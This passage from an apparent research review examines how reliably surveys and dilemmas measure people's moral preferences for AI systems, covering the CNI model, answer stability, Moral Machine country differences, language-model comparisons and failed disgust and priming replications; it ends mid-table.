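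With an error rate of *e*, *U* is 1 − 2*e* and *D* is *e* / 2*e*, which is 0.50 however many mistakes the person makes. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer also gets a *D* of 0.50. In *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* (2025), the average *U* was 0.19 and the average *D* was 0.47. An average *D* near 0.5 is poor evidence that the participants had sincere moral objections to harm, though they may well have had them, because careless answers would produce about the same figure.

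The prescription assumption makes it hard for researchers to sort the dilemmas. *Social class and moral judgment* describes one in which a pregnant woman will die unless a surgeon ends the pregnancy, and the baby is too young to survive delivery. The method counts accepting the operation as a sign of concern for consequences and refusing it as a sign of attachment to rules. But a surgeon could accept it because the woman has a right to life-saving treatment, which is a rule-based reason.

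### What the CNI model adds

Someone who says no to every proposal gets a utilitarian score (*U*) of 0 and a deontological score (*D*) of 1, the same scores as a perfect rule-follower. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues developed the CNI model to separate a dislike of acting from respect for rules. It estimates sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*). In some of its dilemmas a norm forbids an action, and in others a norm requires one. In both groups, acting does more good than harm in some cases and more harm than good in others.

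If the probability of *not* acting is *P*, the model predicts:

| Norm | Acting does more good than harm | Acting does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids the action | *P* = (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)*I* | *P* = *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)*I* |
| Requires the action | *P* = (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)*I* | *P* = *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)*I* |

Someone who never acts now gets an *I* of 1 and zero for the other two, which describes them much better. The model also works for the error-prone person above, who would get a *C* of 0.80 and an *N* of 0. The infallibility problem is therefore less serious here than Quinlan and Cohen imply, at least when mistakes are equally common in all four cells. They are right that the model still counts every mistake as a lapse of concern for consequences or norms, and that it leaves out other kinds of moral reasoning.

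Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin raised a different problem in 2020, and Gawronski, Conway and colleagues defended the model in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (2020). Baron and Goodwin's response, *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (2021), focuses on answers they call "perverse", which go against both the consequences and the norm, such as refusing to act when both favour acting. The model needs a fair number of these answers, because *I* matters only when neither consequences nor norms decide. Baron and Goodwin think people give them mostly when a story leaves it unclear which norm applies or which outcome is worse. If people with psychopathic traits read the ambiguous stories differently, they could get a low *N* without caring any less about norms.

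A developer can guard against this by asking participants which outcome they think is better and whether any rule applies, then using those answers to analyse their choices. This takes longer than inferring everything from the choices, but it tests the prescription assumption directly.

### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), asked people to choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and the patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their dependants and how long they had waited. Six of the choices appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the positions of the patients and the order of their features so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats.

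Researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in a second. In the second study, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time when one patient had a much stronger claim than the other. In controversial cases, the researchers estimated that people changed their answers about 10 to 18% of the time. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer to a repeated question.

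Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the second study's controversial cases, people took longer to answer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 in one case). The changes were also more common when the weights inferred from a person's other answers gave the two patients similar scores. An earlier study by Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found a similar rate in sacrificial dilemmas, with 8 to 20% of participants switching sides.

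These changes limit how accurate any system can appear. Suppose someone picks patient A 85% of the time and patient B otherwise, for no reason that the system can observe. Always predicting A is the best strategy, and it will be right 85% of the time, so even a system that captures this person's values perfectly cannot do better. A developer who sees 85% accuracy on such cases should stop trying to improve the model, because further gains on the same data would come from fitting noise.

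A single answer is a much worse guide to a person's values than the answer they usually give. If someone chooses A 85% of the time and B 15% of the time, a single answer will differ from their usual one 15% of the time. If their answers are independent, two of them will match only about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Taking the majority of three independent answers reduces the chance of recording the wrong one as usual to about 6%, and taking the majority of five reduces it to about 3%.

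Random changes in people's answers matter less when measuring a population's preferences than when measuring one person's. If 60% of people usually prefer patient A and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 15% of the time, about 57% will pick A on any given day, which is still a majority. When opinion is almost evenly divided, random changes can make it unclear which side has the majority.

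### Noise or a change of mind

The Bradley-Terry model predicts some inconsistency even from a person with fixed weights, who would pick patient B 38% of the time in the example at the start of this section. Unstable answers to close calls are therefore compatible with stable values. A person may also be indifferent between two patients, in which case choosing differently each time is reasonable.

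Boerstler and colleagues concluded that people may also change how they decide from one session to the next. They trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models trained on an artificial participant who followed a strict rule agreed on 88.6%. But models of a person with fixed weights who wavers on close calls would also agree less often than the artificial participant's. The researchers also report that models of different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs. This is close to the figure for the same person, but the two aren't fairly comparable, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions and so had far more data.

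A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), has better evidence of real change. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Answers to repeated questions changed 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the patients' advantages were evenly divided. Models from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which would not happen if the changes were pure noise. But the correlation was only −0.12, so most of the instability over these few days was probably not gradual change.

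Participants also changed in different ways, and some relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a system should learn from their earlier answers. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case it should learn from the later ones. The choices look the same either way, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that a developer would need to know people's reasons.

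People with less stable answers were harder to model. Individual neural networks had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. This gap is partly built in, since the researchers grouped people by their inconsistency and then tried to predict their answers. Less obviously, for three of the four sessions used for training, the models made more errors for the least stable group the further they had to predict beyond that session. A system that learns a user's moral preferences once and keeps them would therefore work worst for users with the least stable preferences.

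### Whether people do what they say

A stable answer about an imaginary case could still be a poor guide to behaviour. In 2018, Dries Bostyn and colleagues published an experiment in which people believed that five mice in a cage were about to receive a painful electric shock. Participants could press a button to redirect the shock, which was fake, to a single mouse in another cage. About 84% pressed it, while 66% of people who only read about the situation said they would. Participants' answers to ordinary sacrificial dilemmas didn't predict whether they would press the button.

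More people made the sacrifice in the real dilemma (84%) than said they would in the imagined one (66%), which suggests that imagined dilemmas understate people's willingness to sacrifice for the greater good, at least when the victims are mice. The questionnaires' failure to predict individual behaviour is harder to interpret. Each person made one real decision, and most people made the same one, so there was little variation for any questionnaire to explain. If real decisions are as unstable as those about kidneys, one button press is also a noisy measure of what a person would usually do.

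Dillon Plunkett and Greene replied in 2019 that sacrificial dilemmas are best used to study how people think, and that predicting behaviour was never their main purpose. This is a fair defence of the psychologists, but it doesn't justify a developer treating the answers as a person's values.

Imagined and real choices sometimes agree. In a 2021 study that Paulo and colleagues cite, Anja Bodenschatz and colleagues found that people preferred to leave the outcome of a dilemma to chance both when it was hypothetical and when their decision had real incentives. So the gap between imagined and real choices has to be measured for each kind of decision. We can't measure it for driverless cars if we want to decide their ethics before they go on sale, because, as Awad and colleagues point out, we can collect only hypothetical answers by then.

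Real situations also seldom come with the options listed. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* notes that no everyday choice comes with a table of deaths like the one in the war dilemma, and that people may not notice they are making a moral decision, as when they take the company's pens home. Chatbot users will often be in this position. Someone who asks for help with a reference letter may never consider that it could mislead an employer, and their answers to a list of dilemmas won't reveal whether they would notice this.

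### What a better elicitation would include

A hospital that wants an algorithm to help allocate kidneys could begin by asking people which features should count. If someone thinks past crimes are irrelevant, the program should give them no weight, even if that person's choices lean slightly against former offenders. The remaining questions could then let people choose a lottery or priority by waiting time instead of either patient, with each rule stated in full. Randomly assigning people one of two or three wordings would show which answers depend on the phrasing, as the answers about age did.

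Researchers should mostly repeat the questions that are close calls, since people hardly ever change their answers to easy ones. Spacing the repeats over several days makes participants less likely to remember their earlier answers. If the hospital wants to know what its patients think on average, it should spend most of its budget on recruiting more people, but if it is building a tool to represent one doctor's judgment, it has to ask that doctor the same questions several times.

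When an answer changes, the program could show the person both answers and ask which they stand by and why. It could also show them its inferred weights and let them correct those, as the Moral Machine's sliders did, though the sliders should start from random positions. Some people will remain undecided, and the program should record that instead of forcing them to choose. In a real allocation, it could refer those cases to a committee. Before relying on the program, the hospital should check its predictions against decisions doctors have made about real patients.

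A forced choice shows which listed option a person leans towards at that moment, but it is not enough to establish a stable value that an AI system should learn.

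## How far moral judgments differ between countries

A company that sells a driverless car or a chatbot around the world can assume that a single set of moral preferences fits everybody, or it can assume the opposite. The voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues trained on Moral Machine choices comes close to the first assumption, because it combines everyone's predicted votes into a single decision.

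The other assumption is that each culture needs its own settings. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* that a language model's untuned answers resemble those of one population, so using it worldwide imposes that population's preferences on everyone else. Their program, DISCA, shifts a model's answers towards the preferences of the country it serves. They test it mainly against country averages from the Moral Machine, so both projects depend on what that experiment measured.

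### How the Moral Machine turns choices into weights

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), report the results of this online game, which they launched in June 2016. The car's brakes have failed in every round, and the accidents vary nine attributes:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- pedestrians crossing legally or illegally
- high or low social status
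- fit or less fit
- women or men
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

A session has 13 accidents. One is entirely random, and two focus on each of six attributes: species, number, age, fitness, status and sex. The program sets three more attributes at random in every accident. It draws on about 26 million possible accidents, so a player almost never sees the same one twice.

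The researchers used conjoint analysis, a method that estimates how much each attribute matters when many vary at once. For age, the weight is

ΔP = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)

averaged over everything else in the accidents. Because chance decides whether the young group is in the car or on the road, and whether it is crossing legally, those features affect both age groups equally and cancel out. The weight for age was 0.49. One group survives each accident, so this means that players saved the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%.

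The weight combines how many people have a preference with how strong it is. The same 0.49 would result if each player saved the young in about three accidents out of four, or if 49% of players always saved the young and the rest chose at random. A designer who wants to know whether a minority disagrees also needs the individual answers.

### What players agreed on

The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players also favoured people crossing legally, people of high status, fit people, and women, though less strongly. They had only a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers.

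Awad and colleagues compared these results with the rules that a German government commission proposed for driverless cars in 2017. Like the players, the commission put human life above animal life. It left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. But it ruled out distinctions by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the players' preference for sparing the young, one of their three strongest.

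After playing, 492,921 people answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics changed any weight by as much as 0.1, and none divided players into groups with opposite preferences. For example, both sexes preferred to save female characters, but men's preference was weaker by 0.06.

### The three groups of countries

The researchers calculated separate weights for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They standardised the weights to show how far each country was from the average, then used a program to merge the most similar countries step by step. This produced three clusters, which Bago and colleagues later used to organise their study of personal force. The Western cluster includes North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.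 The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some territories with French influence.

Players in the Eastern cluster favoured the young and people of high status less than players elsewhere did. Players in the Southern cluster favoured the young, people of high status, women and fit people more, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets. The preferences for pedestrians and for people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters.

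Standardising makes the clusters easy to compare but can make modest differences look dramatic. The unstandardised weights for age lie roughly between 0.3 and 0.7 in the 87 countries for which the researchers plotted them against a measure of individualism. A weight of 0.3 means that players would save the young in 65% of accidents, and a weight of 0.7 means that they would do so in 85%. The weights for saving more lives cover a similar range. Players in all of these countries therefore usually save the young over the old and the larger group over the smaller, though how often they do so varies.

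The same clusters appeared among just the players who had relied on the pictures, so translation doesn't explain them. But this kind of analysis will sort countries into groups even if they differ only by degrees. The clusters are a convenient summary, and a developer shouldn't treat them as three separate moral codes. For example, similar answers about car accidents from players in Japan and Saudi Arabia are a weak reason to give both countries the same settings.

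### Many answers from an unrepresentative sample

The experiment collected 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people took part, according to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, so each made about 17 decisions on average. They were volunteers who came across a popular website, and most of those who completed the survey were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college.

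More volunteers make an estimate more precise, but they don't make it more representative. On average, the squared error of an estimate is

bias² + variance / *n*

where *n* is the number of independent answers. Only the second part shrinks as *n* grows. Suppose 60% of a country's adults would save the young in some accident, but 70% of the people who enjoy online games about cars would. A million players would give an estimate of almost exactly 70%, which is ten points too high. A random sample of 400 adults would usually come within five points of the truth.

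To check for this problem, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American players to match the US population on sex, age, income and education. The preferences kept their direction and order, apart from the weak preference for sparing pedestrians. This suggests that imbalances in those four characteristics didn't distort the American results much. Reweighting can't correct for a difference that the survey didn't record, such as an interest in technology, and we can't tell from this check whether it would matter more in India or Nigeria.

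Comparisons between countries are even harder, because each country's volunteers may be unusual in different ways. Where few people have internet access, volunteers are probably less typical of the population than they are in Norway. This could make countries look more different than they are. It could also hide real differences, if young graduates in Lagos and Oslo resemble each other more than they resemble their neighbours.

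Some of the country samples were also small, with sizes ranging from 101 respondents to 448,125. If 101 people each played one session, they would judge about 202 accidents that focused on age. The margin of error for the weight on age would then be about ±0.12, which is a large part of the range between countries.

The researchers defend the data by pointing out that the weights fit other facts about the countries. The more culturally distant a country is from the United States, according to the World Values Survey, the more its players' choices differ from Americans' (a rank correlation of 0.49). Random noise wouldn't produce this pattern, though differences in who volunteered might contribute to it. The researchers also warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

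### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

The same website offered the older trolley problems. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 people's answers to the switch, loop and footbridge cases. In the loop case, as in Ned's story, the trolley spares the five only if it hits the person on the side track. Everyone in the analysis judged all three cases, and each country had at least 200 participants.

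On average across countries, 81% of participants chose to sacrifice one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Smaller studies had suggested the same order, but many had too few participants to reliably detect the difference between the switch and loop cases.

Approval levels varied much more between countries than the ranking of the dilemmas did. To separate real variation from noise, the researchers checked how the results changed as samples grew. The gap between switch and loop converged on a similar value in countries with many participants, so most of its variation was probably noise. The gap between loop and footbridge varied more among those countries, which noise can't explain. Culture seems to influence whether people accept the push in footbridge more than how they distinguish between switch and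 loop.

Approval also depends heavily on how researchers run the study. In the replication by Klein and colleagues, only 17% of participants thought the push was permissible, compared with 51% here. The two studies worded the story and the question differently, and the website's players were unusual. Of the roughly 20,000 who completed a survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. Someone who compared figures for two countries from different studies could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference in culture.

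Americans approved of the sacrifices much more often than Chinese or Japanese participants, as earlier research had found. But the United States had one of the highest approval rates among Western countries, and China and Japan had some of the lowest among Asian countries, so studies that compare only these countries probably exaggerate the difference between East and West.

Awad and colleagues suggest that the variation has to do with relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can make new friends and leave old ones. Other research, conducted in the West, shows that people put less trust in someone who endorses the sacrifice. Losing trust is worse where friends are hard to replace, so people there may avoid an opinion that could alienate their friends. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with approval of the sacrifice at 0.67 for the switch case and 0.64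 for the footbridge case.

These correlations are high, but the confidence interval for the first runs from 0.36 to 0.85, and Asian countries produced most of the pattern. Within Asia the correlation reached 0.95, but across only six countries. *Small-scale utilitarianism* also found high acceptance of sacrifice among horticulturalists in Nicaragua. The theory predicts low acceptance there if small, close-knit communities offer few chances to replace one's friends.

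### Intention in small-scale societies

Online trolley studies can't reach people who live by hunting, herding or small-scale farming. For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were traditional small-scale societies, including the Hadza, the Himba and the people of Yasawa in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community.

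Participants heard stories about someone who took another's bag, poisoned a well, hit somebody or ate a forbidden food. In some versions the person acted on purpose or had a motive. In others the person acted by accident, such as by mistaking the bag for their own, or had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

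Overall, intention multiplied the odds of a more severe rating by five. It made the largest difference in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and no significant overall difference among the Himba or on Yasawa. Intention multiplied the odds by 20 for theft but only by 1.5 for breaking a food taboo.

A second set of stories tested excuses for hitting someone. People in virtually every society largely excused a man who hit an attacker in self-defence, or who had to hit someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. People in Los Angeles judged him much less harshly if he was insane or mistakenly believed he was breaking up a real fight, but on Yasawa neither made any difference. No society excused a man for hitting a weak person because he sincerely believed it would toughen that person up.

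In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue that people everywhere consider intentions in some situations and disregard them in others. Although Barrett led the original study, they reject the conclusion that some cultures care about what people meant and others only about what they did. American law, for instance, holds the owner of a wild animal responsible for any injury it causes, however careful the owner was. In Madagascar, as Astuti and Bloch (2015) describe in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, people expect incest to bring disaster on the community even if the couple didn't know they were related. Yet the same people distinguish carefully between accidentally and deliberately killing a neighbour's chicken.

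Apparent indifference to intention may also reflect a different view of how careful people should be. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may consider it reckless to put anything in a shared well. Such people would blame the man for being careless even though he thought the poison was harmless, and that is a judgment about his state of mind.

Culture and context both affect how much weight people give to intention, and neither is clearly more important. In the original study, that weight varied about as much between societies (a variance of 0.26) as between stories (0.25), and particular combinations of society and story added a similar amount (0.23). Barrett and Saxe note that societies differed about twice as much in how they rated particular stories as in how much weight they gave to intention. That comparison is less relevant because the ratings measure how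 bad people thought each act was, not the role of intention.

A chatbot that advises people on blame should therefore avoid rules such as "intentions don't matter in Fiji". If a user describes an accident, it could ask what precautions people in that society normally expect. It can be more confident in treating self-defence as an excuse, though the study had only about 32 participants in each society.

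### A replication in five African countries

Africa has more than a sixth of the world's people but supplied less than 1% of the samples in a recent audit of leading psychology journals. Adetula, Forscher and colleagues cite this figure in *The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions in Africans*, a replication run with African researchers at 12 sites in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania.

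In the original research, Joshua Rottman and Liane Young studied how the amount of wrongdoing affects Americans' moral judgments. Participants thought it was worse to punch 20 people than to punch one. But when an act seemed impure, such as eating human flesh, they condemned a small amount nearly as strongly as a large one. Before repeating the study, Adetula and colleagues reanalysed the American data because they thought the original statistical analysis made false positives too likely. They estimated that, on a scale from 0 to 100, increasing the amount raised condemnation by 7.7 points less for impure acts than for harmful ones.

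They then doubled the number of stories to 32 and analysed answers from 783 Africans. The pattern was the same, with a smaller difference of 4.6 points. The African participants also rated all the acts as more wrong than the Americans had. As in the trolley results, the pattern of judgments carried over to new countries, but the level changed.

The participants all lived in urban communities, and the researchers excluded some of the original 1,320. Every story came from the United States. The researchers recommend studying moral issues that matter in African societies, which might reveal differences that don't show up with American stories.

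*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, which included five small-scale societies, found that people tended to condemn a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities approved of it.

### Variation between countries and within them

A difference between two countries' averages matters less to a designer if people within each country disagree even more. The study by Barrett and colleagues allows a direct comparison because its statistical model estimated how much the severity of moral judgments varied both between societies and between individuals in the same society.

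| Source of variation | Variance in stories about intention | Variance in stories about excuses |
|---|---|---|
| Overall severity of different societies | 1.05 | 0.37 |
| Overall severity of individuals in the same society | 0.81 | 1.60 |
| Societies' responses to particular stories or excuses | 0.64 | 0.73 |

In the stories about intention, societies differed slightly more than individuals. In the stories about excuses, individuals differed more than four times as much as societies in overall severity, and they still differed more when differences in how societies responded to particular excuses were included. All these estimates are rough because they come from only ten societies. The researchers also chose societies that were very unlike one another, so industrialised countries would probably differ less.

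In the Moral Machine, differences between countries account for at most about 5% of the variation in answers about age, if each country's rate of saving the young lies between 65% and 85%. With that range, the variance between countries can't exceed 0.10², or 0.01, while the variance of single answers is 0.745 × 0.255, or about 0.19. The rest of the variation isn't all disagreement between people, because the accidents also varied and people aren't perfectly consistent.

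Knowing a user's nationality therefore barely helps predict their answer about age, because the best guess in every country in this range is that a player will save the young. Nationality helps more with the footbridge case, where approval averages 51% and varies substantially, so the majority view almost certainly differs between countries.

### Comparing language models with the players

Researchers have also used the Moral Machine to judge language models. For *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) gave its accidents to 52 models from 2024 and earlier. They measured each model's distance from the players' worldwide weights as

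*D* = √Σ(*mⱼ* − *hⱼ*)²

where *mⱼ* is the model's weight for attribute *j* and *hⱼ* is the human one. Larger open models tended to be closer to the players, but newer versions of a model weren't consistently closer than older ones. Many models had the same preferences as people in an exaggerated form. GPT-4's weights for saving humans and for saving more lives were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for the players.

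The distance doesn't distinguish an exaggerated preference from a reversed one. People's weight for pedestrians over passengers is about 0.1. Models with weights of 0.4 and −0.2 are equally far from it, although the second would sacrifice pedestrians to save passengers.

Staying close to the human weights is a sensible goal for a model that *predicts* how people will answer, but a poor one for a machine that has to act. Suppose 75% of people would save a child over an adult in a certain accident. A car that follows the majority will save the child every time, and the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues likewise turns a divided public into a uniform policy. To match the human weight, the car would have to kill the child in a quarter of such accidents, in effect deciding by a lottery that the players never voted for.

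A model's disagreement with the players is not always a fault. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that several Claude models favoured people of low status over people of high status, giving status a weight of −0.3, while the players' choices gave it 0.3. But when players could set the weights themselves, most wanted a car to ignore status, which means a weight of zero. The models and the players' choices were equally far from that.

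Some reported preferences may be artifacts of how the models were tested. Oh and Demberg found that the accidents in an earlier test by Takemoto were unbalanced, with some kinds of victim appearing more often under one answer label than the other. A model that tended to answer "Case 1" regardless of the victims would therefore seem to have moral views. When Oh and Demberg balanced the accidents, some models chose at random on several attributes.

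Dao-Sy and colleagues avoid this by presenting each accident in both orders. For each country, DISCA prompts the model to answer as a young, a middle-aged, an older and a typical citizen. The descriptions of these citizens come from the World Values Survey and are in the country's language. DISCA averages the four results, makes a small adjustment where the adjustment seems reliable, and moves each answer towards the average of its earlier answers for that country.

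Across 20 countries, this reduced the distance from the players' weights by 10 to 24% for six of the seven models tested, and by 3% for the smallest. Simply describing the country's values in the prompt had hardly any effect. The method is useful because it doesn't require retraining the model, but at least three-quarters of the distance remained.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model had learned a country's values. The survey behind the four descriptions is meant to cover the whole population, but the target comes from people who chose to play an online game, most of them probably young men. If DISCA represented older women accurately, its score might get worse. The players also had only two options and couldn't answer that everyone should be treated equally, so a model that copies them has the same limitation. Dao-Sy and colleagues also found improvements on other tests, including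 one on social norms and one on public opinion. Those results are better evidence that the method captures something about a country beyond its players' choices.

### Whether machines should follow aggregated preferences

There are reasons to consult the public even if the public may be wrong. Awad and colleagues point out that somebody must decide in advance how a self-driving car will behave, and that engineers and ethicists shouldn't decide alone. If buyers reject the rules, they won't buy the cars, and any lives the cars would have saved will be lost. A government that overrules a popular preference, as Germany's commission proposed to do with the preference for sparing younger people, should expect to have to explain its decision after the first accident in which a child dies.

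Moral preferences in different countries are worth measuring, but that doesn't justify building them into a machine. In the Moral Machine data, players in countries with greater economic inequality gave more weight to saving people of high status (a rank correlation of 0.41). A car adapted to local preferences would favour an executive over a homeless person most strongly in the places where poor people are already treated worst. Using the worldwide average wouldn't solve the problem, because that average also favours people of high status.

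Other differences are easier to defend. Players in poorer countries and in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally. Where safe crossings are rare and drivers ignore the signals, crossing illegally may be the only way to reach the other side, so it is weak evidence of carelessness. A designer could accept greater tolerance in such places on the general principle that people deserve protection when they have no safer choice. The justification would then be that principle and the local road conditions, and the popularity of the view would only be a clue that those conditions exist.

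Developers who average across countries also have to decide how much weight to give each country, and they can't determine the right weighting from the data. If every respondent counts equally, the country with 448,125 respondents has more than 4,400 times the influence of the country with 101. Weighting countries by population would be fairer in one respect, but might leave 101 volunteers representing millions of people. Weighting all countries equally would favour small ones.

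A defender of aggregation can answer some of these objections by setting limits first. The designer would rule out distinctions by status, sex and similar features as a matter of rights, and consult the public only on the remaining questions, such as how to balance the number of lives against the risk to passengers. The German proposal takes roughly this approach. Public opinion still has a role under this approach, but surveys cannot justify the limits themselves.

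### Where to recruit and what to ask

If a developer only needs to know which of two actions people generally consider worse, surveying a few well-chosen countries may be enough, since the order of the trolley cases was the same in all 42. The effect of personal force also appeared in all three clusters of countries that Bago and colleagues studied. But to find out how many people in a country would approve of an action, the developer has to survey people there. About 400 randomly chosen adults per country would be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two countries. Recruiting them costs more than putting a game online, but their answers would describe the population, not just the people who like such games.

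The stories should come from the places where the system will operate, and the developer should collect reasons as well as ratings. Without the reasons, the developer can't tell whether people in two countries disagree about a moral principle or about the facts, as they may in the case of the poisoned well. An individual user's stated views will nearly always be a better guide than their nationality.

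People in different societies often rank moral cases in the same order but differ in how strongly they approve or condemn. People within the same country also disagree widely. The evidence therefore supports neither one universal set of moral weights nor a separate set for each country.

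## Whether disgust, priming and mood shift moral judgments

Some of the raters a developer recruits will be tired, amused or sitting near an overflowing bin while they work. If such conditions change their answers much, a system that learns from the ratings will partly learn the effects of those conditions. To address this kind of weakness, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" in 2018. Their program would apply the user's own moral principles, but more dispassionately and consistently than people often do. The design is based on the assumption that passing feelings and irrelevant surroundings distort moral judgment so much that a system has to filter them out.

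Some famous experiments seem to support the idea that disgust, priming and mood shift moral judgments. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses one that Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt published in 2005. They hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust whenever they read a particular word, then described a blameless student representative called Dan. When the description contained the word, about a third of participants found Dan morally suspect, with one explaining that "it just seems like he's up to something".

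### A bitter drink

Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz used a simpler method in 2011. Their participants drank water, fruit punch or Swedish Bitters, a herbal digestive remedy, and rated how wrong six acts were from 0 to 100. The acts included shoplifting, taking bribes and eating one's own dead dog. People who drank the bitters judged more harshly than those who drank water (*d* = 1.09) or punch (*d* = 1.22). Among conservatives, the difference between the bitters and the other drinks was larger (*d* = 2.21).

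These effects are very large. The first is not much smaller than the difference of 1.35 that Klein and colleagues found between the switch and footbridge cases in their replication. But only 15 of the 54 people in the analysis had drunk the bitters.

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 experiments in which people were disgusted by something unrelated to the moral question, such as a smell, a picture or a memory. The average effect was d = 0.11, which corresponds to about 0.3% of the variation in judgments. It was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the 19 unpublished ones. After a trim-and-fill correction for publication bias, the average fell to −0.01. Landy and Goodwin regard 0.11 as an upper limit because many of the experiments had confounds.

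In these data, tastes and smells had larger effects than pictures, and imagined disgust had almost none. Defending the effect in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings*, Schnall, Haidt and colleagues argued that tastes are especially powerful. Most of the evidence for this came from the small study with the bitters, which needed replication.

In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues tested whether a bitter drink makes moral judgments harsher, using 1,137 participants in 11 preregistered studies. Participants did find the drink disgusting, rating it 5.84 out of 7, compared with 1.36 for water. But the average wrongness rating was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch. When the researchers pooled the studies, the bitter drink's effect was not distinguishable from zero compared with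 either water or punch, and both differences were reliably smaller than a *d* of 0.30.

One of their analyses did find significantly harsher judgments after bitters than after water. The difference was clearest among people who hadn't guessed the purpose of the study (72.4 versus 67.9). But punch drinkers who hadn't guessed it averaged 72.2, so disgust is a poor explanation. Perhaps any flavoured drink has a slight effect, or the water group's ratings were low by chance. Conservatives did not respond more strongly than liberals, though only 162 took part, too few to rule out a modest difference.

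The six ratings also correlated weakly with one another, with a reliability of about 0.50. That much noise would shrink a true effect by about 30%, but it can't explain why the original study found a much larger effect, because that study used the same six acts.

### People who are easily disgusted

People who are easily disgusted tend to judge others more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, pooled 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23. This is a lasting difference between people, so cleaner surroundings wouldn't remove it. It may also have little to do with disgust. According to *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2017), people who are sensitive to many kinds of feeling make more extreme judgments about many things, not only moral ones.

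A more specific claim about disgust failed to replicate. In 2009, Yoel Inbar and colleagues had 44 people read about a director whose music video encouraged couples to kiss in public. In one version, the couples were gay men. Easily disgusted participants were more inclined to say the director had encouraged the gay men intentionally, which Inbar and colleagues interpreted as a sign of disapproval that people might not admit to. Klein and colleagues repeated the study with roughly 7,000 people and didn't find the predicted pattern.

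### Cleanliness, colour and moral reminders

Priming means exposing people to an idea to try to influence a later judgment without their noticing. In 2008, Simone Schnall, Jennifer Benton and Sophie Harvey reported that cleanliness makes moral judgments milder. In their first experiment, participants unscrambled sentences, some containing words about cleanliness. In the second, everyone watched a disgusting film clip, and some then washed their hands.

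Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely tested in the same year whether a moral reminder reduces cheating. Some students wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and others listed ten books they had read at school. They all then searched grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10 and reported how many grids they had solved. Two randomly chosen students would receive $10 for each grid they reported solving. Some students kept the page with their work, so nobody could check their claims.

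In *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?*, Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014) repeated both cleanliness experiments. In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the cheating experiment in 25 laboratories, 19 of which met the conditions for the main analysis. In the table, a positive *d* supports the original claim.

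| Claim | Original *d* | Original sample | Replication *d* | Replication sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words about cleanliness make judgments milder | 0.60 | 40 | 0.01 | 208 |
| Washing one's hands makes judgments milder | 0.85 | 43 | −0.01 | 126 |
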